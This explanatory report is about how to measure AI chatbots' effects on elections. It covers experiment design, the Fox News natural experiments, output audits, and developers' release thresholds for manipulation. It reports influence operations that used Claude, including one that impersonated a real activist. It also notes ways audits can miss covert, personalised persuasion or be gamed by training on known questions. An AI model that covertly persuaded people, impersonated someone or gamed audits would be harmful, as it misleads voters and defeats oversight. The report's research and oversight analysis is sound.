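To study how effects accumulate, researchers can randomly assign people to have a persuasive conversation now, in a month, both times or never, and survey everyone after the later date. Comparing the group that had only the early conversation with the group that had none shows how much of its effect remains. Comparing the group that had both with the group that had only the later one shows how much the early conversation adds. If the two differences are equal, the effects add up, but if the second is smaller, repetition has diminishing returns.

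This is feasible for open persuasion. If a conversation moves people by 0.36 SD, as in the basic income experiment, and 40% of that remains after a month, about 760 people per group would be enough to detect it. Testing whether the effects add up exactly would take more people, because it compares two uncertain differences.

Answers from before the experiment make every one of these designs cheaper. Most of the chance difference between two groups comes from opinions that people held all along. If earlier answers explain a share R² of the variation in later ones, researchers can remove that part, and the sample they need shrinks in proportion to what is left:

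**people needed with earlier answers = people needed without them × (1 − R²)**

If participants' earlier answers explain 80% of the variation in their later ones, the study needs one fifth as many people. Detecting a 1-point effect then takes 7,800 people per group instead of 39,000, and the number of Facebook invitations falls from 82 million to about 16 million.

Such a large saving is realistic for some questions. The final survey in the experiment by Velez and colleagues had 1,154 people in the covert group and 1,412 in the comparison group. The standard error on their opinion index was 0.018 SD, but would have been about 0.040 SD without adjustment, which implies that earlier information explained about 80% of the variation. By the same calculation, it explained only about half of the variation in answers to the yes/no question about $1,500 a month, so a study of votes may save much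 less than a study of attitudes.

Long panel studies lose participants. In two experiments by Baum and colleagues on breaking up technology companies, only 38% and 54% of participants returned after about a week. The researchers found no sign that dropout depended on which news people had seen, but in a long study of a chatbot, the users it annoys might drop out more often. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) kept about 81% of their 5,432 participants in an experiment on countering false election claims, with a second survey the week after the 2024 vote.

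Researchers also have to decide what participants may do between surveys. In an earlier experiment, on marijuana, Baum and colleagues let some participants choose their own article in the second week. This is closer to how people use media, but later differences may then reflect what participants chose to read next as well as how much of the first article's effect remained. A chatbot study has the same problem if participants keep using assistants between surveys. Banning assistants during that time would make it easier to interpret how the effect fades, but the study would be less like ordinary life.

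### Consent and elections

The least objectionable experiment withholds persuasion from some people. Everyone in the Acronym experiment would otherwise have been eligible for the advertisements, and the experiment only excluded some of them. Yale's ethics board waived its review because an outside organisation had collected the data. Nobody had to volunteer, which avoided the low response rates of the Facebook study. But researchers can withhold only persuasion that already exists, so this approach can't show what would happen if a company began to slant its chatbot.

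Adding persuasion requires a better justification, and usually consent. Full disclosure puts participants on their guard, so researchers often disclose only part of the plan. Allcott and colleagues told people that their feeds might change but not that the study concerned advertising. They also set a rule in advance for stopping a treatment if it affected people's welfare much more than expected, and never had to use it. The survey described in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) went further in hiding its purpose. It supposedly collected political opinions for training AI, but actually tested ways of reducing hostility between political camps. Participants learned this only after data collection had finished.

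Researchers must choose when to give that explanation, called a debriefing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, participants got one at the end of the session. If a debriefing undoes the persuasion, researchers can no longer measure how long the effect would have lasted. Waiting ten months allows that measurement but leaves people misled in the meantime, which is hard to defend if the chatbot told them anything false.

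An experiment run near an election could change the result. If a chatbot moves votes by half a point, treating the 157,000 people needed to detect this would change about 785 votes. In Iowa's 1st congressional district, that would have been enough to reverse the 799-vote result of 2024, because each switch changes the lead by two. To reduce this risk, researchers can spread participants across many districts or assign equal numbers to each side. Neither works well when whole towns are randomised, because that design concentrates the treatment in particular places and requires everyone in a town to receive the same message. Running the study after the election is safer, but participants would no longer have a vote to cast or hear opposing arguments from an active campaign.

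Researchers can also test a chatbot designed to help voters. Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave Californian voters either a chatbot based on the official voter guide or an ordinary digital version of the guide around the November 2024 referendums. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident. Researchers can run experiments like this close to an election with little risk of harm, and can measure how many people use an assistant and how long they remember what it told them. But the results don't show how well a chatbot could mislead people, since accurate information and invented claims may spread and fade differently. Researchers can test one-sided arguments about a fairly harmless policy such as basic income, but people's views on it are probably easier to change than their choice of president.

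### Who controls the experiment

Only the provider can assign users to different versions of its assistant, and it has a commercial interest in the result. In the 2020 study, the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Meta still selected the users to invite, used its own software to classify advertisements as political, and delivered the treatment. The researchers had planned to continue into December, but the experiment ended on election day because Meta unexpectedly stopped showing political advertisements.

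Acronym kept the list of voters in the control group but lost the full list of those in the treatment group. The researchers could analyse two million people only because an employee happened to have saved part of the missing list, and that part excluded everyone over 55. Facebook reported that it had found about 60% of the treatment group among its users, but would not reveal which people. An outside body should therefore hold a copy of the assignments from the first day, along with a record of which version each person received.

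Researchers can work without the provider, as Chmel and colleagues did, but they must then measure use through quizzes, surveys and any browsing histories participants agree to share. Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, which gave them full control over the treatment but a much smaller sample than a provider could assign. To make the assistant feel more familiar, they asked people who already used AI to have their usual chatbot summarise their preferences for the new one to use.

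## What can be learned without a randomised study?

Without a randomised study, researchers can measure how many people AI reaches and whether its answers favour one side, but seldom how many opinions it changes. The main exception is a natural experiment, in which chance or an unrelated decision exposes some people to an influence but not others like them. Economists used one to estimate that Fox News shifted the American presidential vote by a fraction of a percentage point. Chatbots offer fewer such opportunities because they usually become available to everyone at once.

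### How Fox News became a natural experiment

Fox News, a conservative television channel, launched in October 1996. Local cable companies had limited room for new channels and made their deals with Fox at different times. By the 2000 presidential election, one town might have the channel while its neighbour did not. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared voting in 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had Fox News.

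Towns with Fox News were larger and more urban than towns without it, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 5.9 points in towns with the channel and by 7.1 points in towns without it, as if Fox News had reduced the Republican vote. DellaVigna and Kaplan instead compared towns in the same area, adjusting for population and cable system size. Fox News then appeared to have raised the Republican share by 0.4 points in comparisons within a congressional district, and by 0.7 points within a county.

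These estimates are correct only if similar neighbouring towns would have changed their votes by the same amount without Fox News. This identifying assumption cannot be tested directly, but DellaVigna and Kaplan checked some of its consequences. Before the channel existed, towns that had Fox News by 2000 had not been moving towards the Republicans any faster than towns without it. Towns that got it only between 2000 and 2003 showed no extra Republican gain in 2000.

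Only about a third of the population could get the channel, so the national effect was smaller, at 0.15 to 0.2 points or about 200,000 votes. Even so, the channel shifted an estimated 10,800 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537.

The result was sensitive to the data and methods. An earlier draft, which gave small towns the same weight as large ones and included several hundred towns with unreliable data, found no effect. The researchers had good reasons to change both, but a result that depends on such choices deserves some caution.

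*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2014) later reported a bigger problem. According to better data, nearly 40% of the places that DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News on cable in 2000 did have it. Random errors of this kind normally make an effect look smaller, so if these errors had been random, correcting them should have raised the estimate. The estimate instead fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points, which suggests that the errors were not random.

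Martin and Yurukoglu used another natural experiment, based on channel numbers. People watch channels with low numbers more, and cable companies often gave new channels whichever number was free. Fox News's cable channel number did not depend on how Republican an area had been in 1996. It also did not predict Fox News viewing among local satellite subscribers, who all had the same national channel list. A number low enough to add 2.5 minutes of viewing a week raised the Republican share by 0.3 points among the people who watched more because of it. Using a model fitted to these data, Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican vote in 2000 by 0.46 points nationally, more than twice DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate.

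Even this much data could not reveal very small effects. DellaVigna and Kaplan's standard error was about 0.15 points, so their minimum detectable effect was about 0.4 points. Suppose that, for some arbitrary reason, chatbot use was 5 percentage points higher in some towns than in others, and it moved the extra users' votes by 2 points. The towns' results would differ by 0.1 points, which a study as precise as theirs would almost certainly miss.

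### Which AI events could work the same way?

The Fox News studies were possible because the channel reached similar places at different times and stayed for years, and because each place published its election results. Few AI events have all these features.

Staggered launches come closest. A company may release an assistant in some countries or languages before others, but countries differ from each other far more than neighbouring towns do, and each has its own elections. Staggering the launch across randomly chosen accounts would be the provider-run experiment described in the previous section.

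A national ban can last for months, but people can get around it. Anthropic reports that people working for Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach its chatbot Claude from Iran, where access is blocked. A ban may also follow a political dispute that itself changes opinions.

The timing of a chatbot outage is usually unrelated to politics, but most outages are too short to have a measurable effect on votes. Suppose a chatbot fails for the whole day before an election, when 1% of voters would have asked it about their vote, and each conversation would have moved their votes by 5 points on average. The outage would change the result by 0.05 points. Even if it affected only half the country, so that researchers had a comparison group, they would need to survey about 16 million people in each half to detect the difference. Some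 users would also switch to another chatbot.

Researchers could also study an abrupt change in a chatbot's behaviour. When Grok began raising "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025, they could in principle have compared its users' opinions before and after. But that same month, the United States admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees, and Donald Trump confronted South Africa's president with the genocide claim at the White House. The only comparison group would have been people who did not use Grok, and Grok's users may have followed that news more closely or reacted to it differently.

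The Grok episode was at least obvious. If a company subtly slanted its chatbot's answers, researchers might not know when the change began, and so could not compare opinions before and after it.

One natural experiment has already used data on AI, but it measured exposure, not whether chatbot use affects elections. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used the dates of state primaries to estimate that an election raised the political share of conversations by about 20%. As with Fox News, the analysts checked related outcomes and found no similar rise in conversations about geopolitics or personal finance. Google searches about primaries had already risen in those states by April, the baseline month, so the true increase was probably larger.

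### Output audits

An output audit can show when a chatbot's answers change. The auditor repeatedly asks the chatbot the same political questions, scores how far each answer favours one side, and looks for a change in the scores.

The auditor also has to decide how large a shift should raise an alarm. Suppose an auditor asks 400 questions a day and scores the answers from −1 (strongly favours the left) to 1 (strongly favours the right). If the score for each question typically varies by 0.5 from day to day, the standard error of the daily average is 0.5 ÷ √400 = 0.025. An alarm set at three standard errors would go off by chance about once a year for each chatbot, so an auditor watching 12 chatbots would get a false alarm about once a month. Raising the threshold to four standard errors, a shift of 0.1, would cut that to less than once every three years.

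That alarm would miss a slow drift of 0.02, but a second alarm on the 30-day average would probably catch it, because that average has a standard error of about 0.005.

Developers already run tests of this kind on their own models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether a model treats opposing political views with equal depth. A model that defended one position at length and the other in a single sentence would score badly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%. Anthropic published its method and questions, so outsiders can repeat the test. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also mentions a political bias evaluation.

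Anthropic runs its test before each launch, so the test cannot detect later changes. A company can alter a chatbot's behaviour at any time by editing its system prompt, the instructions the chatbot receives with every conversation. Outside auditors therefore need to test the version the public uses, and keep testing it. Sarah Cen's team showed that this is feasible by questioning a dozen models almost every day during the 2024 American election campaign. Auditors should also keep some questions secret so that a company cannot train its model to answer them well.

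An audit can still miss covert persuasion. If auditors ask only about politics, they will miss political claims in a conversation about baseball, so they should include ordinary requests too. Personalised persuasion is harder to catch. The covert chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues argued against each person's existing view, so an auditor who averaged its answers across users might have found almost no slant. If the auditor had used a new account, the chatbot would have had no recorded view to oppose. To catch such a system, auditors would need test accounts with different histories and opinions.

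Even a perfect audit would measure only attempted influence. The scores may also shift for legitimate reasons, such as a scandal that makes accurate answers about a candidate more negative.

### How developers monitor influence operations

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to change what people believe or do, for example through fake accounts or fake news sites. Developers can sometimes detect one while its operators are still using a chatbot to write the material. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that the company can no longer see an operation once the content is published, and must then rely on public information and other companies' data.

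The numbers of posts produced, people reached and opinions changed can be very different. In the largest publishing operation that Anthropic described, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. But most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

View counts can be just as misleading. A Turkish technology company sold a platform that ran about 1,000 fake accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysian voters. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views, but users could choose how many artificial views to generate. One request was for a million of them in support of the prime minister.

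Developers usually rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo designed to compare how far operations spread. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, argues that researchers cannot practically measure changes of opinion while an operation is running. But a message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and researchers can track its spread. The scale has six categories:

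1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its starting point.
3. It spreads to several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

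Two OpenAI reports also used the scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers operations in Argentina and Africa, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that probably came from China. The table compares some of the cases:

| Operation | Source | What happened to the content | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
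| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Anthropic | no sign that it reached real people | One |
| Posts blaming American data centres for higher electricity bills | OpenAI | little or no engagement | One |
| The French agency's fake news sites | Anthropic | little visible engagement | Two |
| Pro-Russian material in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | a radio station broadcast it daily | Four |
| Posts and articles defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | OpenAI | fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but regional news sites ran some articles | low Four |

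The Argentine case shows why the category is a poor guide to audience size. An article on a small news site can put an operation in Category Four, while a post seen by millions on one platform may stay in Category Two. Nimmo describes the scale as a measure of potential impact and warns that actual impact may differ.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that need to go viral but has limits for others. For example, Anthropic found an operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group that used Claude to impersonate a real activist. Claude copied the activist's style from about 8,400 messages, then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The operation rated only Category Two, but a private conversation with someone you trust may be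 far more persuasive than a widely shared post.

The reports probably give an incomplete picture of how common such operations are. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and neither company can monitor people who run freely downloadable models on their own computers. Anthropic also shut down several operations before they could build an audience, so the low reach is partly a result of the monitoring and does not show how far the operations would have spread otherwise.

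### Access to data

Developers hold the best data on exposure, and outsiders usually see only summaries. The study of state primaries, for example, used data on the share of conversations about each of nearly 1,200 topics, by month and state. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic leaves out any figure based on too few conversations. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, but only eight had enough political conversations to appear in the data. This rule would also tend to exclude conversations about small local contests, where voters are more likely to ask a chatbot for help deciding.

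Volunteers can provide more detail by donating their chat histories and answering surveys. Researchers could then see what a chatbot told each person and whether that person's opinions changed afterwards. But people who donate may differ from other users, and may first delete their most sensitive conversations. The sample would also need to be large. If 2,000 people each donated 65 conversations, and 0.5% were mainly about politics, researchers would have only about 650 political conversations.

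The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks such as harm to elections. These are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The Act predates ChatGPT and has no separate category for chatbots. Researchers can therefore more easily use the Act to study a chatbot built into a designated service, such as Grok on X, than a standalone chatbot, which the Commission would first have to classify as a platform or search engine.

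One simple improvement, suggested by Brennen and colleagues, would be to add a yes/no field to public advertising archives to show whether each advertisement used AI. Researchers could then count such advertisements without searching for them by hand.

### Combining the evidence into a range

Estimates of exposure, output and effect can be combined even if no single study measures all three. Suppose a widely used chatbot began to favour one side in an election. A rough estimate of its effect would be:

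**shift in the vote = share of voters who ask it × net share of answers that favour one side × lasting effect of a slanted conversation**

The ranges below are illustrative, but existing evidence suggests plausible values for two of them:

| Term | Low | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of voters who ask | 5% | 15% | British voters who had used chatbots to decide how to vote; American voters who planned to get political information from them |
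| Net share of slanted answers | 10% | 100% | an assumption, until an audit measures it |
| Lasting effect | 1 point | 8 points | slightly more than an average 2016 campaign advertisement; 40% of the effect of the open conversation about basic income |

Multiplying the low values gives a shift of 0.005 points, and multiplying the high values gives 1.2 points. All three terms are unlikely to be at the same extreme, though. If they are independent, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the shift is about 0.015 to 0.4 points. (This treats each term as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

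Better data would narrow the range, but how much would depend on what the data showed. If an audit found that half the answers favoured one side, the range would become about 0.04 to 0.4 points. If usage data then showed that 10% of voters had asked the chatbot, the range would be 0.05 to 0.4 points. An audit that found no slant would be more useful, because it would bring the whole range close to zero, unless the audit had missed personalised persuasion.

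The effect of Fox News is a rough check on the upper end. The two studies put its national effect in 2000 at between about 0.15 and 0.46 points, so a shift of 0.4 points would mean the chatbot had about as much influence as a new national news channel. A shift of that size would have reversed Pennsylvania's 2024 Senate race, though not quite the presidential result in Wisconsin.

The remaining eightfold uncertainty is entirely about the lasting effect on people who choose to ask. They could be committed partisans who are hard to persuade, or undecided voters looking for help with an obscure contest. Audits and usage data can't show how their votes would change.

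## What should release thresholds rest on if the population-level effect cannot be measured?

A release threshold can rest on the largest population-level effect that a model could plausibly have, given how persuasive it is and how many people will talk to it. Developers can estimate both, even though nobody can measure the effect itself. They also need a limit on how often the model misleads people, because a model may be persuasive by giving people good information. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has published a threshold that works this way.

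### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and brought it back

In December 2023 OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks under which it rated each model's persuasiveness as low, medium, high or critical. A medium-rated model could write content about as persuasive as a typical newspaper article. A high-rated model would be as persuasive as someone who changes opinion across a whole country, and a critical-rated model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or lower.

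These levels mixed persuasiveness with reach. National leaders change many minds partly because millions of people hear them, and an experiment can't show whether a model would have an audience like that.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires each risk the company tracks to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not explain which of these criteria persuasion failed. Measurability is an obvious candidate, and so is the last criterion, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back. However, an election result normally stands even if voters later regret it. A drawback of requiring measurability is that the harder a harm is to detect, the less reason a company has to track it.

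The same update created research categories for possible severe risks that did not yet meet the criteria, and persuasion was not one of them either. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

The subject returned in 2026 under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, lists it as one of four systemic risks and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) but none for manipulation. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory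 and thinks that monitoring after release may address such risks better than testing models beforehand.

### Google DeepMind's critical level

Google DeepMind has kept a threshold for manipulation. It announced this "critical capability level" in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still labels it exploratory (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to an extent that would probably add to harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company would have to add safeguards and write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

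The April version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. CBRN weapons and misalignment have one, but manipulation does not. A model that could shift an election by half a point might therefore not reach any level, unless the company counted that shift as severe.

Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security against theft for models at the critical level, because it expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. This reasoning is reasonable for a crude campaign that journalists can expose, but less convincing for a small, private effect, because people can't defend themselves against something nobody has noticed.

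Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the threshold to a study of 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot with instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while others read flashcards with common arguments. The chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards on most measures, but its results were well below the "alert threshold", which the company sets below the critical level to give early warning.

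The report also found no statistically significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result is weak evidence that the new model was no more persuasive. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, as many as were in the whole chatbot group, the minimum detectable effect on a yes/no outcome would have been about 10 percentage points.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a largest effect with an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with a baseline without AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The odds are the share of people who changed divided by the share who did not. If 20% of people changed without AI, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% changed after talking to the chatbot, a gain of 27 points. If only 5% changed without AI, it would mean about 16%, a gain of 11 points. Google DeepMind did not publish the odds ratio that would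 trigger the alert, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

The latest report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), devotes about 14 pages to manipulation, including threat models, an assessment against the critical level and independent testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse describes tests of the safeguards for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons but has no section on manipulation.

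### Other companies and the European Code

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities that the company assesses, alongside cybersecurity and CBRN weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of these frameworks, set no persuasion threshold in the version of October 2024. Anthropic acknowledged there that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but thought that nobody yet understood the capability well enough for the company to make commitments about it.

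The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its description of harmful manipulation emphasizes long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Signatories must assess this risk before release, keep monitoring it afterwards, and hold a model back if the risk is unacceptable. They must also define measurable tiers for each of the four risks the Code names, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

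OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of how it follows the Code. The framework has no tiers for manipulation, so it does not appear to meet that last requirement. But the Code does not specify what such a tier should measure, and there are at least five possibilities.

### Waiting for proof of harm

A threshold could require proof that a model, or a very similar one, had already harmed a population. This would prevent restrictions based on speculation. It would also work for very large effects, such as a ten-point swing, which would probably show up in polls.

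If a release threshold required proof of population-level harm, every model with a small effect would pass. Detecting a half-percentage-point effect on votes takes about 157,000 people per group, and the effect doesn't exist until the model is in wide use. Results can also take years, and a developer would have replaced its model several times by then. Proof of harm is a good reason to withdraw a model, but a developer can't be expected to have it before release.

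### Comparing a model with human persuaders

OpenAI's 2023 levels rested instead on how persuasive the model was compared with people. A developer can test this before release with a few hundred participants, but the result depends largely on which people the model is compared with. Chatbots have already beaten coached elite debaters, so a rule against releasing anything more persuasive than the best humans would block models that people already use. If the benchmark were someone who could change opinion across a country, probably none of these models would exceed it.

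Comparisons with other material have the same weakness, because the result depends on the material chosen. Chatbots beat a short video in the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, but a longer or better video might have beaten the chatbots. In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the cards strengthened beliefs more often than one version of the chatbot did. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests of new models on this line of research, so a model's score depends partly on who wrote the cards.

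GPT-5 was nearly twice as persuasive with one set of instructions as with another. OpenAI says it treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what users will later achieve. A persuasiveness test should therefore use the most effective instructions known, and testers should still add a safety margin to the result.

But even a perfect test of persuasiveness would leave out exposure.

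### Adding exposure

Multiplying the effect by exposure fixes this:

**largest plausible effect = projected exposure × upper bound on the lasting effect**

The upper bound is the largest effect per exposed person that the evidence has not ruled out. Suppose it is 5 percentage points, and a regulator prohibits models that could shift the national vote by more than 0.5 points. If 2% of voters will have persuasive conversations with the model, the largest plausible effect is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points and the model passes. The same model fails if 50% of voters will have such conversations, because the effect could then be 2.5 points.

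The table gives the largest plausible shift, in points, for other combinations:

| Voters exposed | If the upper bound is 1 point | If it is 5 points | If it is 8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

On this basis, a regulator would approve a particular deployment of a model rather than the model itself. The same chatbot might pass on a small website but would fail as the default assistant on every phone. Google DeepMind already considers the scope of a deployment when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but only for models that have reached one of its capability levels.

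The exposure projection could be wrong. One based on how people used Claude in late September 2026 would have been far too low by Election Day. With a 5-point upper bound and a 0.5-point limit, exposure can't exceed 10%, so the approval should lapse or require a new assessment if monitoring shows that it has. OpenAI already records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might stop applying, so this rule would fit its existing procedures.

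Exposure can also be much higher in one region than it is nationally. If the exposed 2% of voters all lived in a region with a tenth of the electorate, exposure there would be 20% and the vote there could shift by 1 point. An evaluator should calculate the effect separately for any contest where people are likely to rely on the chatbot, such as a primary or a referendum.

Multiplying upper bounds also tends to overstate the effect, as it did in the earlier example of a slanted chatbot. Evaluators could instead use the upper end of a 90% range, as long as they choose the method before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer could pick whichever calculation lets its model pass.

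The calculation treats each model separately, although their effects can add up. If five companies each released a model that could shift the vote by 0.4 points, all would pass, but together they could shift it by 2 points if they leaned the same way. Google DeepMind's framework makes this more likely because it lets the company count the availability of similar models with weak safeguards as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. That may be true of each release considered alone, but every company could make the same argument. Only a regulator or an agreement between companies could limit the total.

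Finally, an average says little about harm that is severe but affects only a few people, so that needs a separate assessment.

### How often a model manipulates

An evaluator could instead test the model's tendency to manipulate, known as its propensity. This captures process harm, the harm in trying to manipulate someone whether or not the attempt succeeds. It also takes much less work than measuring a change in votes, because a second model can check the transcripts and the evaluator doesn't have to recruit voters.

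Such tests can detect very rare behaviour. If a model manipulates in none of n test conversations, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 conversations without a single case. Google DeepMind reports that outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. The 3 ÷ n bound holds only for conversations like those tested, and real users may bring up subjects that the testers didn't think of.

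Propensity also varies between models and over time. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 four leading models almost always tried to persuade people on controversial and conspiratorial topics when the test called for it. They tried less often on clearly harmful topics. In the newer tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and Google's had worsened, so a developer would have to repeat the test for each new model.

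The main limitation of measuring how often a model tries to manipulate people is that it doesn't show whether the attempts succeed. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made it better at changing minds. The company relies mainly on the human study when it assesses the critical level, because that level concerns deliberate misuse. A model that never manipulates unprompted may still do so when instructed, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it to manipulate.

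A model with a low propensity to use manipulative tactics could still have a population-level effect. A chatbot that used only accurate, relevant arguments, but always for the same party, might pass every test for such tactics and still change an election. High propensity also isn't enough to show that a model would have a population-level effect. A limit on propensity is therefore useful alongside the exposure calculation but can't replace it.

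### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release limits exposure while evaluators are still learning about the model. A developer might make it available to 1% of voters, then 10%, then everyone who wants it, and decide in advance what would stop the rollout. If the upper bound on the model's effect is 5 points among voters with access, it could shift the overall vote by at most 0.05 points in the first stage and 0.5 in the second.

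The stages can also serve as an experiment. If the developer randomly chooses who gets the new model first, it can compare them with people who are still waiting, as in the provider-run design. Comparing a few thousand people in the first stage could reveal a very large effect but not a half-point one, and a month-long stage could not show what happens after years of use. Passing a stage is therefore evidence only against harms that the stage was large and long enough to detect.

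The rules for stopping also need to account for repeated checks. If a developer checks one measure every week and stops whenever a result is significant at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After several false alarms, the developer may start to ignore them. A stricter standard for each check reduces false alarms, but real problems then take longer to detect.

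Stopping a staged release is also hard in practice, because by the last stage people and businesses depend on the model, and every week of delay costs the developer money and may send customers to a rival. A rule that lets the developer's own executives decide whether a warning is serious enough would probably not stop many releases. An outside body with access to the data could make that decision, or at least disclose when the company overrides its own rule.

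None of this works for a model that anyone can download. The developer can't choose who gets it, count their conversations or take it back. Nobody can guarantee that exposure to such a model will be low, so an evaluator should use a high estimate of exposure from the start.

### Testing beforehand or monitoring afterwards

There are good arguments for OpenAI's preference for monitoring. A test before release can't show who will misuse a model or how many people they will reach. Besides persuasive text, influence operations need accounts, money and websites, which investigators can trace. In the French advertising agency's operation, for example, the AI-written articles mattered less than the agency's failure to find readers, which a laboratory test of the model's writing would have missed.

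A small effect is as hard to detect after release as before, so a company that sees no sign of harm in its usage data has learned almost nothing about whether its model changed how people voted.

That reply rules out monitoring for changes in opinion, but not monitoring for exposure and outputs. A developer can count how many users ask for help with their vote. It can also check how often the answers favour one side or make false claims, and which business customers have built persuasive chatbots with its model. These are the inputs to the exposure calculation, and the developer can act on them without detecting a change in votes.

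Suppose half of all voters use a chatbot for political questions and the upper bound is again 5 points. The effect could be as large as 2.5 points if every answer favoured the same side. If an audit shows that the net share of slanted answers is at most 10%, the maximum effect falls to 0.25 points, within the 0.5-point limit. The limit would allow a net slant of up to 20%. An audit can detect a slant that large with a few hundred questions, unless the persuasion is personalised.

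However, a developer could not do all of this after release. It needs an upper bound on the effect per conversation before it can say how much exposure or slant is acceptable. It should get that bound from an experiment with consenting adults, not from its customers. Measuring how long the effect lasts would take months, so for new models the developer could assume a figure based on earlier research, such as 40% of the effect remaining after a month, and correct it later.

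Monitoring also has to be fast enough to be useful during a campaign. A monthly report would be adequate for most of the year but too slow in the last fortnight before a vote, when political use rises sharply and there is no time to correct an error. Monitoring is also limited to what the developer can see. Once somebody publishes a chatbot's text on another platform, the developer no longer knows who reads it, so a limit on exposure to that text has to rely on outside estimates, which are likely to be poor.

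### The cost of each mistake

Since the evidence leaves a wide range of possible effects, any threshold will sometimes be wrong. Releasing a harmful model may change the result of an election, and with it several years of policy. Restricting a harmless one deprives people of something useful. The case for restriction depends on both costs and on the probability of harm. If p is the probability that a release would be harmful, H is the cost of wrongly releasing the model and B is the cost of wrongly restricting it, restriction has the lower expected cost when:

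**p > B ÷ (B + H)**

Suppose that withholding a general-purpose model unnecessarily would do four times as much damage as harmful persuasion, because people also use the model for medicine, programming and schoolwork. Withholding it would be justified only if the probability of harmful persuasion was above 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Now suppose the developer instead blocks only automated political campaigning, and that doing this unnecessarily would do a tenth as much damage as the persuasion. If the block would prevent all the harm, it is justified once the probability exceeds about 9%. If it would prevent only half, the probability must exceed about 17%.

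The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why whether to release or withhold a model is usually the wrong question to debate. Much weaker evidence can justify a narrow restriction that imposes little burden than would be needed for a burdensome one. Examples of such narrow restrictions include labelling chatbots that campaigns run, banning hidden instructions to favour a candidate, and delaying a major change to political answers until after an election.

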